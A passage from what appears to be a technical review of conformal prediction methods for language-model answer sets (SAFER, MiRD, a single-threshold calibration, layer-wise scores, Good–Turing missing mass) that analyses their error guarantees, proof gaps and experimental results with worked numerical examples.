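| TriviaQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 5% | 40% | 43.0% | 41.8 ± 2.0% |
| ScienceQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 5% | 10% | 14.5% | 12.6 ± 2.2% |
| CoQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 25% | 10% | 32.5% | 27.4 ± 1.6% |
| CoQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 10% | 32.5% | 31.5 ± 1.8% |

The average error was below the joint bound in every reported case. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the average budget was 7.9 draws, and filtering at β = 0.10 reduced the average set to 5.5 answers. SAFER does not merge answers with the same meaning, so some of those answers may be repeats.

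The budget of 7.9 agrees well with the failure rates that Hu and colleagues measured for this size of Llama 3.1 with a similarity threshold of 0.6. To certify 5 per cent with 1,000 calibration questions, SAFER can accept at most 38 failures, or 3.8 per cent. Hu and colleagues found 4.9 per cent at five draws and 3.4 per cent at ten, so 3.8 per cent corresponds to about eight draws.

Wang and colleagues also cut the share of TriviaQA questions used for calibration from half to a tenth, and the average error stayed within the bound. The guarantee doesn't weaken with less data, but certification gets harder. With 200 calibration questions, SAFER can certify a 5 per cent limit only if sampling fails on four or fewer, or at most 2 per cent. Judging from Hu and colleagues' figures, LLaMA-3.1-8B would usually need more than 20 draws to reach that rate.

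Tests with other admission rules are less informative about the joint bound, because the filtering results for ROUGE-L, entailment and a judging model use α = 0.5, a target that nearly any budget meets. With ROUGE-L on TriviaQA and β = 0.05, for example, LLaMA-3.1-8B had a total error rate of 14.9 per cent, far below the bound of 52.5 per cent.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, without access to token probabilities, so they scored its CoQA answers by frequency. With α fixed at 0.25, the total error was 22.9 per cent at every joint bound from 28.75 to 40 per cent, the same as before filtering. The filter apparently removed no correct answers until β was above 0.2, probably because of ties in the frequency scores.

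At a joint bound of 47.5 per cent, the average error jumped to 39.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points. These figures do not show that many runs exceeded the bound, even though the average plus one standard deviation is above it. The average and spread would be almost the same if the filter removed nothing in a third of the runs, leaving the error at 22.9 per cent, and dropped a whole tier of answers in the rest, for an error of 47 per cent. In that case, no run would have exceeded the bound. Only the individual results could show whether any did. Either way, a frequency score gives the user little control over how much the filter removes.

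### Does the joint guarantee hold with high probability?

Wang and colleagues claim that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the total error rate is at most α + β − αβ. They repeat the claim in their conference slides. The bound for the sampling stage holds with that probability, but conformal risk control gives only a marginal guarantee for β.

With 900 successes, β = 0.1 and no ties, the filter's true error rate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point and exceeds 10 per cent for nearly half of all calibration sets. Results varied similarly in the tumour experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Over 1,000 random splits with a 10 per cent target, loss averaged 9.87 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so a large share of the splits must have exceeded the target.

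Large overshoots are rare. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) cites a 2012 result by Vovk that, for split conformal prediction, the chance of a significantly higher error rate becomes vanishingly small. In the example with 900 successes, about one calibration set in 20 would give the filter an error rate above 11.7 per cent.

The sampling stage can also offset some of the excess, because its safety margin usually makes the true failure rate lower than α, but whether this is enough depends on the settings. Suppose α = 0.05, the true failure rate at the certified budget is 3 per cent, and 970 of 1,000 calibration questions are successes. At β = 0.1, the total error exceeds the joint bound for about 3 per cent of calibration sets, which is within δ = 0.05. At β = 0.4, the filter's error rate varies more, and the total error exceeds the joint bound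 of 43 per cent for about one calibration set in five. The two separate guarantees therefore do not imply the high-probability claim.

The experiments also suggest this. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on TriviaQA at β = 0.10, the bound was only 0.8 standard deviations above the average error. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about a fifth of the runs would have exceeded it. Some of that spread comes from measuring the error on only 1,000 test questions, which alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. Without this noise, perhaps one calibration set in seven would give a true error rate above the bound, still well over one in 20. This estimate is rough, and counting the runs that exceeded the bound would be a better test than using the averages.

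SAFER also has a smaller problem, similar to the one with LofreeCP's choice of λ₁ and λ₂. It chooses its budget and its threshold on the same calibration questions. An exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, illustrates how reusing data in this way can make the usual guarantee inexact. The effect is probably slight in SAFER, because the choice of budget depends on whether sampling succeeded and not directly on the scores the filter uses.

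A team could fix both problems by choosing the budget on one half of the calibration questions and the threshold on the other. The total error rate, averaged over the second half, would then be at most α + β − αβ with probability at least 1 − δ over the first half. However, the bound on sampling failure would be looser. If 50 of 500 questions fail, the bound is 12.5 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent if 100 of 1,000 fail.

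This guarantee is still an average over thresholds. To get one for the threshold it deploys, the team could apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to the filter as well and allow each stage a failure probability of δ/2. The bound on sampling failure would then rise to about 13 per cent. The filter would also have to keep more answers. With 450 successes in the second half and β = 0.1, it could lose the correct answer on at most 32 of them, instead of the 44 that conformal risk control allows.

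## March 2026: the lowest error rate a sampled set can reach

SAFER needs two error rates, one for sampling and one for filtering, and calibrates its filter only on questions where sampling succeeded. The method Li and colleagues released in March 2026 takes a single error rate, α, for the whole system and calibrates on every question. It also estimates the minimum achievable risk, which is the lowest α the samples allow.

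### One threshold for both kinds of failure

The system draws M answers to each question and gives each answer a reliability score F between 0 and 1. At threshold λ, it keeps answers with F of at least 1 − λ, so a higher λ keeps more of them. A calibration question has a loss of 1 if the resulting set contains no admissible answer, and 0 otherwise.

If the model produced an admissible answer, the loss drops from 1 to 0 once λ is high enough to let in the best-scored one. If it produced none, the loss is 1 at every λ. Li and colleagues choose the lowest λ at which

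(number of calibration questions with a loss of 1, plus 1) ÷ (N + 1) ≤ α

This is the conformal risk control rule that SAFER applied to successes only.

In the 1,000-question example with α = 0.2, the rule allows 199 misses, because 200/1,001 is just under 0.2. As with LofreeCP, 100 of them are sampling failures, so the filter can cause up to 99. The table shows how the filter's share changes with the target.

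| α | Misses allowed | Left for the filter | As a share of the 900 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 299 | 199 | 22.1% |
| 0.2 | 199 | 99 | 11.0% |
| 0.15 | 149 | 49 | 5.4% |
| 0.12 | 119 | 19 | 2.1% |
| 0.101 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 99 | Impossible | Impossible |

Halving the target error rate from 0.3 to 0.15 cuts the filter's error allowance by three quarters. Close to the limit, a few unusual questions determine the threshold. At α = 0.101, the filter must keep even the worst-scored of the 900 correct answers, which enlarges the set for every other question.

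LofreeCP's full calibration was already two years old, but it had no rule for recognising targets that the samples cannot meet. *SConU* supplied one in April 2025, using the same formula as Li and colleagues, and also kept every calibration question. It noted that a system would have to list the entire output space for some questions to meet a stricter target.

### Why the guarantee needs a finite threshold

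The simplest proof is the rank argument from the multiple-choice exam. Each question gets the nonconformity score (1 − F) of its best admissible answer, or infinity if it has none. The new question's score is at or below the 801st-lowest calibration score with probability at least 801/1,001. When it is, and the 801st score is finite, the new question has an admissible answer and the filter keeps that answer.

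With 200 or more sampling failures, the 801st score is infinite. Every new question's score is then at or below the threshold, even when the question has no admissible answer, so the argument no longer implies anything about coverage.

Strictly, then, the argument bounds the probability that the method finds a finite threshold and the set still misses. This qualification matters when the target α is close to the true failure rate. It hardly matters if the failure rate is 10 per cent and α is 0.2, because 200 failures in 1,000 would be about ten standard deviations above the average.

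The published proofs do not account for this. Li and colleagues equate the new question's expected loss with the average loss over all N + 1 questions at the calibrated threshold. That would be correct if the threshold were fixed in advance, but the calibrated threshold depends on the first N questions and not on the new one. *Beyond Surface Statistics*, an April 2026 paper that uses the same calibration, treats a score at or below the threshold as equivalent to coverage, which is false when the score and threshold are both infinite. Neither gap affects targets well above the failure rate.

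### The floor is an estimate

The minimum achievable risk is the number of sampling failures divided by N + 1. In the example this is 100/1,001, or 9.99 per cent. Li and colleagues' theorem guarantees coverage for any α at or above this minimum.

A user who asks for an error rate of 10 per cent meets that condition, but no threshold satisfies the rule. Even if the system keeps every answer, the left side of the rule is 101/1,001, or 10.09 per cent. The mismatch arises because the loss on the new question is unknown. Li and colleagues describe counting it as 1, the worst case, but their formula for the floor counts it as 0. With N calibration questions the difference is 1/(N + 1), which is negligible when N is 1,000 and about one percentage point when N is 100.

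Chance variation in the calibration set is a bigger problem. Suppose the model's true failure rate is 10.5 per cent and the user sets a target of 10 per cent. About 29 per cent of calibration sets would contain 99 failures or fewer, so the rule would find a threshold. Teams with those sets would get no warning, and their true error rate would be at least 10.5 per cent. SAFER's safety margin limits such wrong approvals to 5 per cent of calibration sets. A team using the single-threshold method could get similar protection by treating any target within about two percentage points of the estimated floor as out of reach.

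Other researchers describe the same limit. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) requires 1 − α to be below the share of calibration questions with a correct answer among the samples. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, writes that coverage cannot exceed matchability, his term for the probability that the reference answer to a question drawn from the population matches a sampled one. Matchability depends on the model, the sampling settings and the matching rule, and the share measured on the calibration questions is an estimate of it.

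Azizi's own method shows why sampling failures have to rank last. It orders groups of answers from most to least frequent and scores a question by the total share of answers in the groups ahead of the one that matches the reference. A sampling failure has no matching group and gets 1, the worst score. The method then divides every score by a weight that grows with the model's uncertainty about the question. A sampling failure with a weight of 2 therefore drops to 0.5, while a success with a score of 0.8 and a weight of 1.1 drops only to 0.73. With a threshold of 0.6, the calibration would count the failure as covered and the success as missed.

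Azizi's theorem accounts for this by subtracting the failure rate from the guaranteed coverage. With α = 0.2 and a sampling failure rate of 10 per cent, it guarantees only 70 per cent coverage across all questions. Giving failures an infinite score after the division would restore the guarantee to 80 per cent.

### How the method scores an answer

Li and colleagues' reliability score combines three signals. The first is TokenSAR, from *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023), which measures how unlikely the generated words were under the model, with more weight on the words that carry the meaning. *CoT-UQ* (2025) gives a formula in which each token contributes its negative log-probability multiplied by its relevance.

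Suppose the model answers "It was Lewis", with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3 and relevances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The weighted sum is about 1.04, close to the 1.20 that "Lewis" alone would get. Without the weights, the sentence would score 2.00. The weights therefore reduce the penalty that SAFER's score places on full sentences.

The second signal is the answer's average similarity to the other samples. The method rescales both signals within each question so that, across the M samples, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then combines them into a number between 0 and 1.

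It then multiplies that number by the third signal, which is the size of the answer's meaning group divided by the size of the largest group, raised to a chosen power. If 12 of 20 samples are "Upton Sinclair", six are "Sinclair Lewis" and two are "Ernest Hemingway", the multipliers at a power of one are 1, 0.5 and 0.17.

All three signals compare an answer with other answers to the same question, so the score loses most of the information about the model's overall uncertainty. The largest group gets a multiplier of 1 whether it holds 18 of the 20 samples or two. LofreeCP included an entropy term to distinguish these cases. Leaving that term out doesn't affect the coverage guarantee, but it probably makes the sets larger than they need to be.

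### Six datasets and five models

The experiments covered general trivia (TriviaQA), questions about a passage (CoQA), science (SciQA), medicine (MedQA and MedMCQA) and finance (Financial-QA-10K), with 4,000 questions from each. Li and colleagues rewrote the science and medical questions as open-ended ones. The models were Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Vicuna-13B and Qwen3-14B. The researchers sampled 20 answers per question from each model and averaged the results over 100 random splits into calibration and test halves.

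Coverage stayed close to or above the target whenever α was at least the estimated floor, and typically fell short of the target when α was below the floor. The same pattern held at similarity thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Both results are expected, because splitting one dataset at random makes the two halves exchangeable. The experiments therefore confirm that the procedure works as designed, but they do not test it on users whose questions differ from the calibration set.

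Li and colleagues used beam search for the single-answer baseline. Beam search extends several partial answers in parallel and returns the most probable one it finds. As the admission rule became stricter, the gap widened between that answer's accuracy and the share of questions with at least one admissible sample.

They read this gap as evidence that models hold more knowledge than a single answer shows. The gap is the most that choosing perfectly among the samples could add, and a real filter would recover less. Part of the gap may come from the grading, because 20 answers give the rule more chances to accept a wrong one. If it wrongly accepted 1 per cent of wrong answers independently, it would accept at least one of 20 wrong answers about 18 per cent of the time. A stricter rule should reduce such mistakes, so they cannot easily explain why the gap widens under one. A more likely reason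 is that 20 attempts give the model more chances to match the reference's wording, which matters more under a strict rule.

Set sizes fell as α rose, and stricter admission rules generally required larger sets. Li and colleagues suggest measuring a model's uncertainty by its average set size. But the raw count can mislead because it includes repeats. A model that gives one answer 18 times and a model that gives 18 different answers could both have a set size of 18.

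Merging answers with a similarity above 0.9 made the sets smaller in all the reported comparisons, and it makes the count more meaningful. But the merging happens after calibration, so the theorem does not cover it. Two answers can be near-duplicates while one scores 0.71 against the reference and the other 0.69. If the system keeps the second, a covered question becomes a miss under the 0.7 rule. Merging the candidates before calibration, in the same way for every question, would avoid this.

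Coverage and set sizes on TriviaQA changed little when Li and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset for calibration instead of half. They compared the two only at targets above both estimated floors, so the results do not show how a smaller calibration set affects decisions near the floors. If the true failure rate were 7.6 per cent, for example, its estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points with 2,000 calibration questions and 1.3 with 400.

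### A score from inside the model

When Li and colleagues removed parts of their reliability score, coverage barely changed but set sizes did. *Beyond Surface Statistics* starts from the same observation. It replaces the reliability score with one based on the model's internal computation, but keeps the calibration, including the infinite score for sampling failures, and has the same floor on the error rate.

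A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one determines the next token. The method applies the model's output step to every layer, which gives a next-token distribution at each depth. It then measures how improbable the sampled answer is at that layer with the question in the prompt and without it:

information at a layer = average surprise without the question − average surprise with the question

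If "Sinclair Lewis" has an average surprise at one layer of 9 without the question and 2 with it, that layer contributes 7. The method adds up the contributions from all the layers, rescales the totals so that a question's samples range from 0 to nearly 1, and averages them over the samples that give the same answer. The final score is the mean of this average and the answer's frequency. The method requires access to the model's hidden states, which commercial systems generally do not provide.

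The table compares this score with a *SConU* baseline on open questions, at α = 0.3 and with ten samples per question.

| Dataset and model | Set size, baseline | Set size, layer-wise | Error, baseline | Error, layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.30 | 1.98 | 21.5% | 19.2% |
| TriviaQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.24 | 1.92 | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| CoQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.42 | 2.09 | 22.3% | 22.6% |
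| CoQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.36 | 2.03 | 22.0% | 22.1% |

The sets shrank by about 14 per cent in all four cases, with fewer errors on TriviaQA and about the same number on CoQA. But with about 2,000 calibration questions and no ties, the error rate should be very close to 30 per cent. The observed rates were lower, so both methods kept more answers than the target required, and the results don't show how small either method's sets could have been.

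Ties are a plausible cause, and the layer-wise formula can create them. If all the samples for a question are identical, their highest and lowest totals are equal, and the rescaled value is 0 for every sample. Every unanimous answer therefore gets the same score, 0.5. An answer to another question with 12 votes out of 20 and the highest information would score about 0.8, so the formula as written rates this contested answer as more reliable than a unanimous one. The authors may have handled this case separately in their code.

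### What a better score can repair

At a fixed target and without ties, a better score reduces the number of wrong answers the user has to read, but not the number of misses. In the example with α = 0.2, the rule lets the filter lose 99 correct answers whether the score is good or bad.

If a score could separate admissible answers from all others perfectly, the user could ask for α = 0.101 and get only correct answers on the 900 successes and an empty set on each of the 100 failures. With a random score, the same target would mean keeping nearly all the samples for every question. Both systems would miss 100 questions. A better score allows smaller sets at error rates close to the lowest reachable one, but only a change to the samples or to the admission rule can change that lowest rate.

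This also limits how much a score can help when the test questions differ from the calibration questions. *Beyond Surface Statistics* calibrated on one subject of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and tested on another. On average over five models, the layer-wise score lowered the error from 14.4 to 11.9 per cent and the set size from 2.17 to 1.80 answers. The paper presents this as an empirical gain, not a guarantee, because the calibration and test questions are no longer exchangeable.

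Floors also differ between subjects. *SConU* computed one for each MMLU-Pro subject with LLaMA-3.1-8B, and the highest was 28 per cent. If a team calibrated at α = 0.2 on a subject with a 10 per cent floor and then took questions from the subject with the 28 per cent floor, it would miss at least 28 per cent of them, whatever score it used.

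## May 2026: separate bounds for sampling and selection failure

A single threshold controls the total error rate, but the total does not show whether errors come from the model or the filter. MiRD, short for "miscoverage risk decomposition", bounds the two sources of error separately. Hu and colleagues released it in May 2026, two months after the single-threshold method.

The user fixes the sampling budget, M, in advance. Stage one estimates how often M draws include no admissible answer. Stage two sets the filter's threshold for a target error rate α, which here applies only to questions where sampling succeeded. MiRD then combines the two rates into a bound on the total error rate.

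### Stage one: the average failure rate

For each of the N calibration questions, the researcher draws M answers and records a 1 if none is admissible and a 0 otherwise. The stage-one estimate is

(number of sampling failures + 1) ÷ (N + 1)

In the 1,000-question example, this estimate is 101/1,001, or 10.09 per cent. By the theorem, the true sampling-failure rate, p, is at most the average of the estimate over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn.

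To prove it, call the records Z₁ to Z_N, and let Z_{N+1} be the unknown record of a new question. Because the questions are exchangeable, all N + 1 records have the same expected value, p, and so does their average, (Z₁ + … + Z_{N+1})/(N + 1). The stage-one estimate is this average with Z_{N+1} replaced by 1. Since Z_{N+1} cannot exceed 1, the estimate is at least p on average.

Putting 1 in place of Z_{N+1} adds (1 − p)/(N + 1) on average, or about 0.09 percentage points in the example. Even this small margin is unnecessary, because every record has the expected value p, so the plain failure rate (100/1,000 in the example) also equals p on average. Conformal risk control needs the extra 1 because it uses the calibration data to choose a threshold, but in stage one the user has already fixed M, so nothing is chosen from the data.

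Stage one therefore amounts to measuring the failure rate. A team has only one calibration set, and the estimate from it can easily be too low. If the true rate is 10 per cent, about 48 per cent of calibration sets with 1,000 questions contain 99 failures or fewer, which puts the estimate below the true rate. Hu and colleagues call the estimate a proxy whose expected value bounds the failure rate, and distinguish it from a confidence bound.

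### Stage two: scoring the reference answer

ConU and TRON left sampling failures out of calibration because those questions had no admissible sample to score. MiRD instead scores the reference answer, which every calibration question has. The score is one minus the share of samples that have the same meaning as the reference. That share is zero in a sampling failure, so the score is 1, the maximum. The threshold is the score at rank ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉ among all N calibration questions.

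MiRD uses the reference answer only to compute this score and never adds it to the candidate set. *COPU* (2025) adds the reference answer to the candidates whenever the samples do not include it, even for test questions. Every question then has a correct candidate, but a deployed system cannot do this because it has no reference answer to add.

Let s be the share of successfully sampled questions on which the filter removes every admissible answer. By the miscoverage identity, the total error rate is p + s(1 − p). If stage two keeps s at or below α, then

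total error ≤ p + α(1 − p) = α + (1 − α)p

The factor (1 − p) is at most 1, so dropping it gives the simpler bound α + p. This is larger by αp because it includes filter failures on questions where sampling has already failed. Hu and colleagues then replace p with the average stage-one estimate. The substitution is safe because both bounds rise with p. Substituting the estimate only in the factor (1 − p) would not be safe, because overestimating p makes that factor too small.

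At α = 0.2, the example's two bounds are about 30 and 28 per cent. The tighter bound has the same form as the bound for TRON and SAFER, α + β − αβ, but uses an estimated sampling-failure rate instead of a target.

### The scores are not exchangeable

The proof that s is at most α uses the rank argument. It assumes that, when sampling succeeds on the new question, the score of its best admissible answer is exchangeable with all N calibration scores. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is stronger than assuming that the questions are exchangeable.

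For their score, the exchangeability assumption is false whenever sampling can fail. With five samples, an admissible answer has at least one vote, so its score is at most 0.8, while a failed calibration question scores 1. If the scores were exchangeable, the new question would score 1 as often as a calibration question does, which is 10 per cent of the time in the example, but it never scores 1. If sampling never fails, stage one is unnecessary.

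As a partial check, Hu and colleagues suggest taking the calibration questions where sampling succeeded and comparing the reference answer's score with the lowest score of any admissible sample. This check cannot detect the mismatch above because it excludes the sampling failures that cause the mismatch.

It could detect a different problem that arises because MiRD uses one test to admit answers and another to group them. Suppose the admission function accepts both "Lewis", with three votes out of five, and "Sinclair Lewis", with one, but the grouping step keeps them apart. If the grouping step puts the reference in the smaller group, the reference scores 0.8, although the best admissible answer scores 0.4. This error only raises the threshold. But if the grouping step puts the reference in a large group of answers that the admission function rejects, the reference's score is too low, and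 the threshold may be too low as well.

*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) explains that when a guarantee applies only to selected test cases, those cases are no longer exchangeable with the full calibration set. It therefore calibrates on a "reference set", a subset of the calibration data that is still exchangeable with the selected case. In MiRD, the selected cases are the questions on which sampling succeeded, so the natural reference set is the calibration questions on which it also succeeded. Discarding the failures is correct for a guarantee about successes alone, although Hu and colleagues criticise ConU for doing so because they say it distorts the calibration data.

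### Why the guarantee still holds

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues give a second argument that does not need the faulty assumption. It uses a theorem by Angelopoulos and colleagues, which shows that calibrating on the successes alone gives the usual coverage for a selected new case, as long as the selection rule treats all cases symmetrically. Checking each question for an admissible sample satisfies this condition.

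In the example, successful-only calibration at α = 0.2 sets the threshold at the 721st of 900 scores. The 100 failures all score 1, so adding them puts them at the end of the list. The required rank rises from 721 to 801, so the threshold rises or stays the same. A higher threshold keeps every answer that a lower one keeps. Any question covered under successful-only calibration is therefore still covered, and s is at most α.

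This argument depends on the failures ranking last. Suppose MiRD scored the reference answer by its probability under the model, so that an unsampled answer could get a good score. If all 100 failures scored below the threshold, the 801st score in the full list would be only the 701st among the successes. The threshold would be lower than under successful-only calibration, and the argument would fail. The appendix also assumes that both methods give successful questions the same scores, which ignores the grouping problem.

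### Comparison with a single threshold

Because failures rank last, full calibration with the same score would choose the same threshold as MiRD. Full calibration limits the total error rate to α, subject to the earlier qualification about targets close to the sampling-failure rate. At α = 0.2, it leaves about 199 misses among the 1,000 calibration questions, while MiRD's bounds would allow about 301 and 281.

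The bounds are loose because they count the sampling failures twice. Under full calibration, these failures already use up half of the allowed misses, so the filter can lose only 11 per cent of the successes. But the bounds assume it loses 20 per cent, and then add the sampling failures again.

The table compares the error rates on the 1,000 calibration questions with MiRD's tighter bound.

| α | Total error, full calibration (MiRD's threshold) | Total error, successful-only calibration | MiRD's tighter bound |
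|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0% | 14.4% | 14.6% |
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 18.9% | 19.1% |
| 0.2 | 19.9% | 27.9% | 28.1% |
| 0.3 | 29.9% | 36.9% | 37.1% |

The tighter bound is almost exactly the error rate of successful-only calibration, the method MiRD was meant to improve on, so it describes that method better than it describes MiRD.

In the first two rows, the required rank falls among the failures. The threshold is therefore 1, so the filter keeps everything and the only failures left are sampling failures. No threshold would satisfy Li and colleagues' rule at either target, but MiRD can accept both because its α does not cover sampling failures.

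A user who wants a total error rate of at most 20 per cent should use full calibration and report 20 per cent as the bound. If the user wants the filter to lose at most 20 per cent of the correct answers the model finds, successful-only calibration does this with smaller sets, and α + (1 − α)p describes the total error rate. MiRD has the larger sets of full calibration but only the weaker guarantee of successful-only calibration.

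### Improving the model or the filter

Separating the two failures is more useful for diagnosing errors than for bounding them, because a looser threshold can fix only selection failures. On TriviaQA, with five samples and the bi-entailment rule, Hu and colleagues found that sampling failed on 17.8 per cent of questions for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 6.9 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version. If the total error rate can be at most 20 per cent, the filter can fail on at most 2.7 per cent of the questions where sampling succeeded for the smaller model, but about 14 per cent for the larger one. A team using the smaller model should therefore improve the sampling before the filter.

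A team can make this diagnosis without MiRD's bounds, just by counting the calibration questions without an admissible sample and those on which the filter removed every admissible answer. Li and colleagues' minimum achievable risk is already the first count divided by N + 1. MiRD's contribution is to report the two rates side by side.

If sampling failures dominate, distributing the same total number of draws differently across questions may help. MiRD gives every question the same budget, and Hu and colleagues suggest adaptive budgets as future work. In October, *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction* (2026) set out a version of this problem, which is to choose the number of samples for each input to minimize the expected size of the prediction set, while meeting a coverage target and staying within an average sampling budget.

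In the earlier mixture of questions, each draw had a 50 per cent chance of being correct on 80 per cent of the questions, a 5 per cent chance on 12 per cent, and no chance on the other 8 per cent. A system that could tell these groups apart might draw six answers for each question in the first group, 27 in the second and none in the third. It would average about eight draws per question and fail on about 12 per cent of questions, roughly the same failure rate as drawing 20 answers for every question. In practice, the system would have to estimate a question's difficulty without knowing its answer.

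### Tests on three datasets

Hu and colleagues used 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, 7,983 from CoQA and 2,000 from Natural Questions, a harder dataset of questions from real users. They tested eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on TriviaQA, six on CoQA and two on Natural Questions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Vicuna and OpenChat families. Most of the filtering tests used five samples per question, and the results are averages over 500 random splits into calibration and test halves.

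The average stage-one estimate was higher than the average failure rate on the test questions in every reported case. On TriviaQA, the filter lost less than a fraction α of the successes for all eight models, and the total error rate stayed below both of MiRD's bounds. The total error rate also stayed below the bounds on the other two datasets and on TriviaQA with 20 samples.

MiRD's filter lost fewer correct answers than ConU's at the same α for all eight models on TriviaQA. This is expected from the argument about nested sets, since MiRD's threshold is at least as high. The result does not show that MiRD is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, because ConU can produce the same sets at a lower α if both methods use the same score. In the 1,000-question example, successful-only calibration at α = 0.111 puts the threshold at the 801st score, where MiRD puts it at α = 0.2.

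### Larger sets for harder questions

Hu and colleagues also argue that MiRD's set sizes indicate difficulty better. They called a question easy if the model's top-ranked answer was admissible and hard otherwise. They left out questions on which sampling had failed, and counted answers after removing duplicates.

On TriviaQA with Vicuna-7B, the difference in average set size between hard and easy questions was larger for MiRD than for ConU. On CoQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, MiRD gave hard questions larger sets than easy ones at the stricter targets. ConU's difference was small or negative at most targets, so hard questions sometimes got smaller sets. Hu and colleagues conclude that keeping the sampling failures in calibration preserves the link between set size and difficulty.

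The threshold alone could explain this. Suppose the 1,000 calibration questions have the following scores, this time with ties.

| Votes for the correct answer, out of five | Score | Questions | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 150 | 650 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 100 | 750 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 80 | 830 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 70 | 900 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

At α = 0.2, MiRD uses the 801st score, which is 0.6, so an answer needs at least two votes. Successful-only calibration uses the 721st, which is 0.4, so an answer needs three.

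If the votes split four to one on an easy question and two, two and one on a hard one, MiRD keeps one answer to the easy question and two to the hard one. Successful-only calibration keeps one answer to the easy question and none to the hard one, because no answer to the hard one has three votes. The hard question's set is therefore one answer larger than the easy question's under MiRD, and one answer smaller under successful-only calibration. At α = 0.1, however, successful-only calibration would use the 811th score, which is also 0.6, and return the same sets as MiRD.

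A fairer comparison would set both methods to lose the same share of correct answers. Angelopoulos and Bates also want harder inputs to have larger sets, but they warn that a wide range of set sizes does not prove that the large sets go to the hard inputs. One of their checks measures coverage separately for sets of different sizes, which would expose empty sets because their coverage is zero.

### What 500 random splits can show

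The stage-one experiment was almost certain to succeed, because the estimate must exceed the test failure rate on average, whatever the model, dataset or admission rule. On TriviaQA, each split puts 4,000 questions in the calibration half and 4,000 in the test half. Averaged over all possible splits, both halves have the failure rate of the whole pool. The stage-one formula then adds a margin of (1 − failure rate)/4,001, or about 0.02 percentage points, to the calibration half's failure rate.

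The published margins are about this size. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with five samples and the default rule, the average estimate was 4.91 per cent and the average test failure rate 4.86 per cent. The margin ranged from 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points across the 28 combinations of model, admission rule and budget that Hu and colleagues tabulate for TriviaQA. About this much variation is expected from using 500 random splits instead of every possible split.

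Angelopoulos and Bates recommend repeated splits to check that an implementation is correct. The experiment does that, but it does not test whether the estimate would hold for a different group of users. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial change in the questions may require recalibration. Calibrating on TriviaQA and testing on Natural Questions would show how much such a change matters.

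Averaging also hides the results of individual splits. Both halves come from one pool, so a calibration half with fewer failures than average leaves more in the test half. At a pool failure rate of 4.86 per cent, the stage-one estimate would be below the test failure rate in about half of the splits. Reporting the share of the 500 splits in which the error rate exceeded the bound would have given some idea of how much the results vary.

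This affects the claim that MiRD's stage-one bound is "substantially tighter" than the Clopper–Pearson bound that SAFER uses. With 4,000 calibration questions, a failure rate of 4.86 per cent and δ = 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson bound is about 5.5 per cent and the Hoeffding bound about 6.8 per cent. MiRD's estimate is lower than both, but its guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average. The Clopper–Pearson bound is below the true failure rate for at most 5 per cent of calibration sets, whereas MiRD's estimate is below it for nearly half. If holding on average were enough, the plain failure rate would be just as valid and even tighter. For a team that calibrates once and then deploys the system, the stronger guarantee is worth the extra 0.6 percentage points.

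## 2025 and 2026: detecting the questions on which sampling failed

A user who knows only that the failure rate is 10 per cent cannot tell whether the set of answers on the screen is one of the failures. Neither MiRD nor SAFER identifies the individual questions on which sampling failed.

Two methods try to detect the questions on which sampling failed. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues introduced conformal prediction with a query oracle (CPQ) in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, which appeared in June 2025 and at NeurIPS later that year. CPQ estimates how likely the model is to give an answer that it has not given yet. CAELUM, which Azizi released in November 2026, uses classifiers trained on questions where the outcome of sampling is known.

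### Counting the answers seen once

The missing mass of a question is the probability that the next draw will be an answer that no earlier draw has produced. It depends on answers that nobody has seen, but the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, needs only a count:

estimated missing mass = number of answers seen exactly once ÷ number of draws

Suppose a model answers the question about the Nobel laureate named Sinclair ten times. It gives "Upton Sinclair" five times, "Sinclair Lewis" twice, and "Ernest Hemingway", "John Steinbeck" and "Pearl Buck" once each. Three answers appear exactly once, so the estimate is 3/10.

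This works because each of the ten draws was equally likely to come last. The last draw would have been a new answer only if none of the other nine had produced it, which is true of three of the ten draws. New answers were therefore still appearing about 30 per cent of the time.

The estimate covers all new answers, right or wrong. Here the correct answer is already among the samples, so a missing mass of 0.3 would be a false alarm.

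The count also depends on how the method groups answers by meaning. Noorani and colleagues grouped answers by using Llama 3 8B to check whether one answer entails another. When they tried three other grouping methods on TriviaQA, the results hardly changed.

### When another draw is worth its cost

Each draw lowers the missing mass by less, on average, than the one before. A draw lowers it only if it produces a new answer, and then by that answer's probability, so an unseen answer with probability p contributes p × p to the expected fall. Once the common answers have appeared, the rare ones that remain contribute very little.

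Noorani and colleagues estimate the fall from the number of answers seen exactly twice:

estimated fall from the next draw = 2 × number of answers seen exactly twice ÷ (number of draws)²

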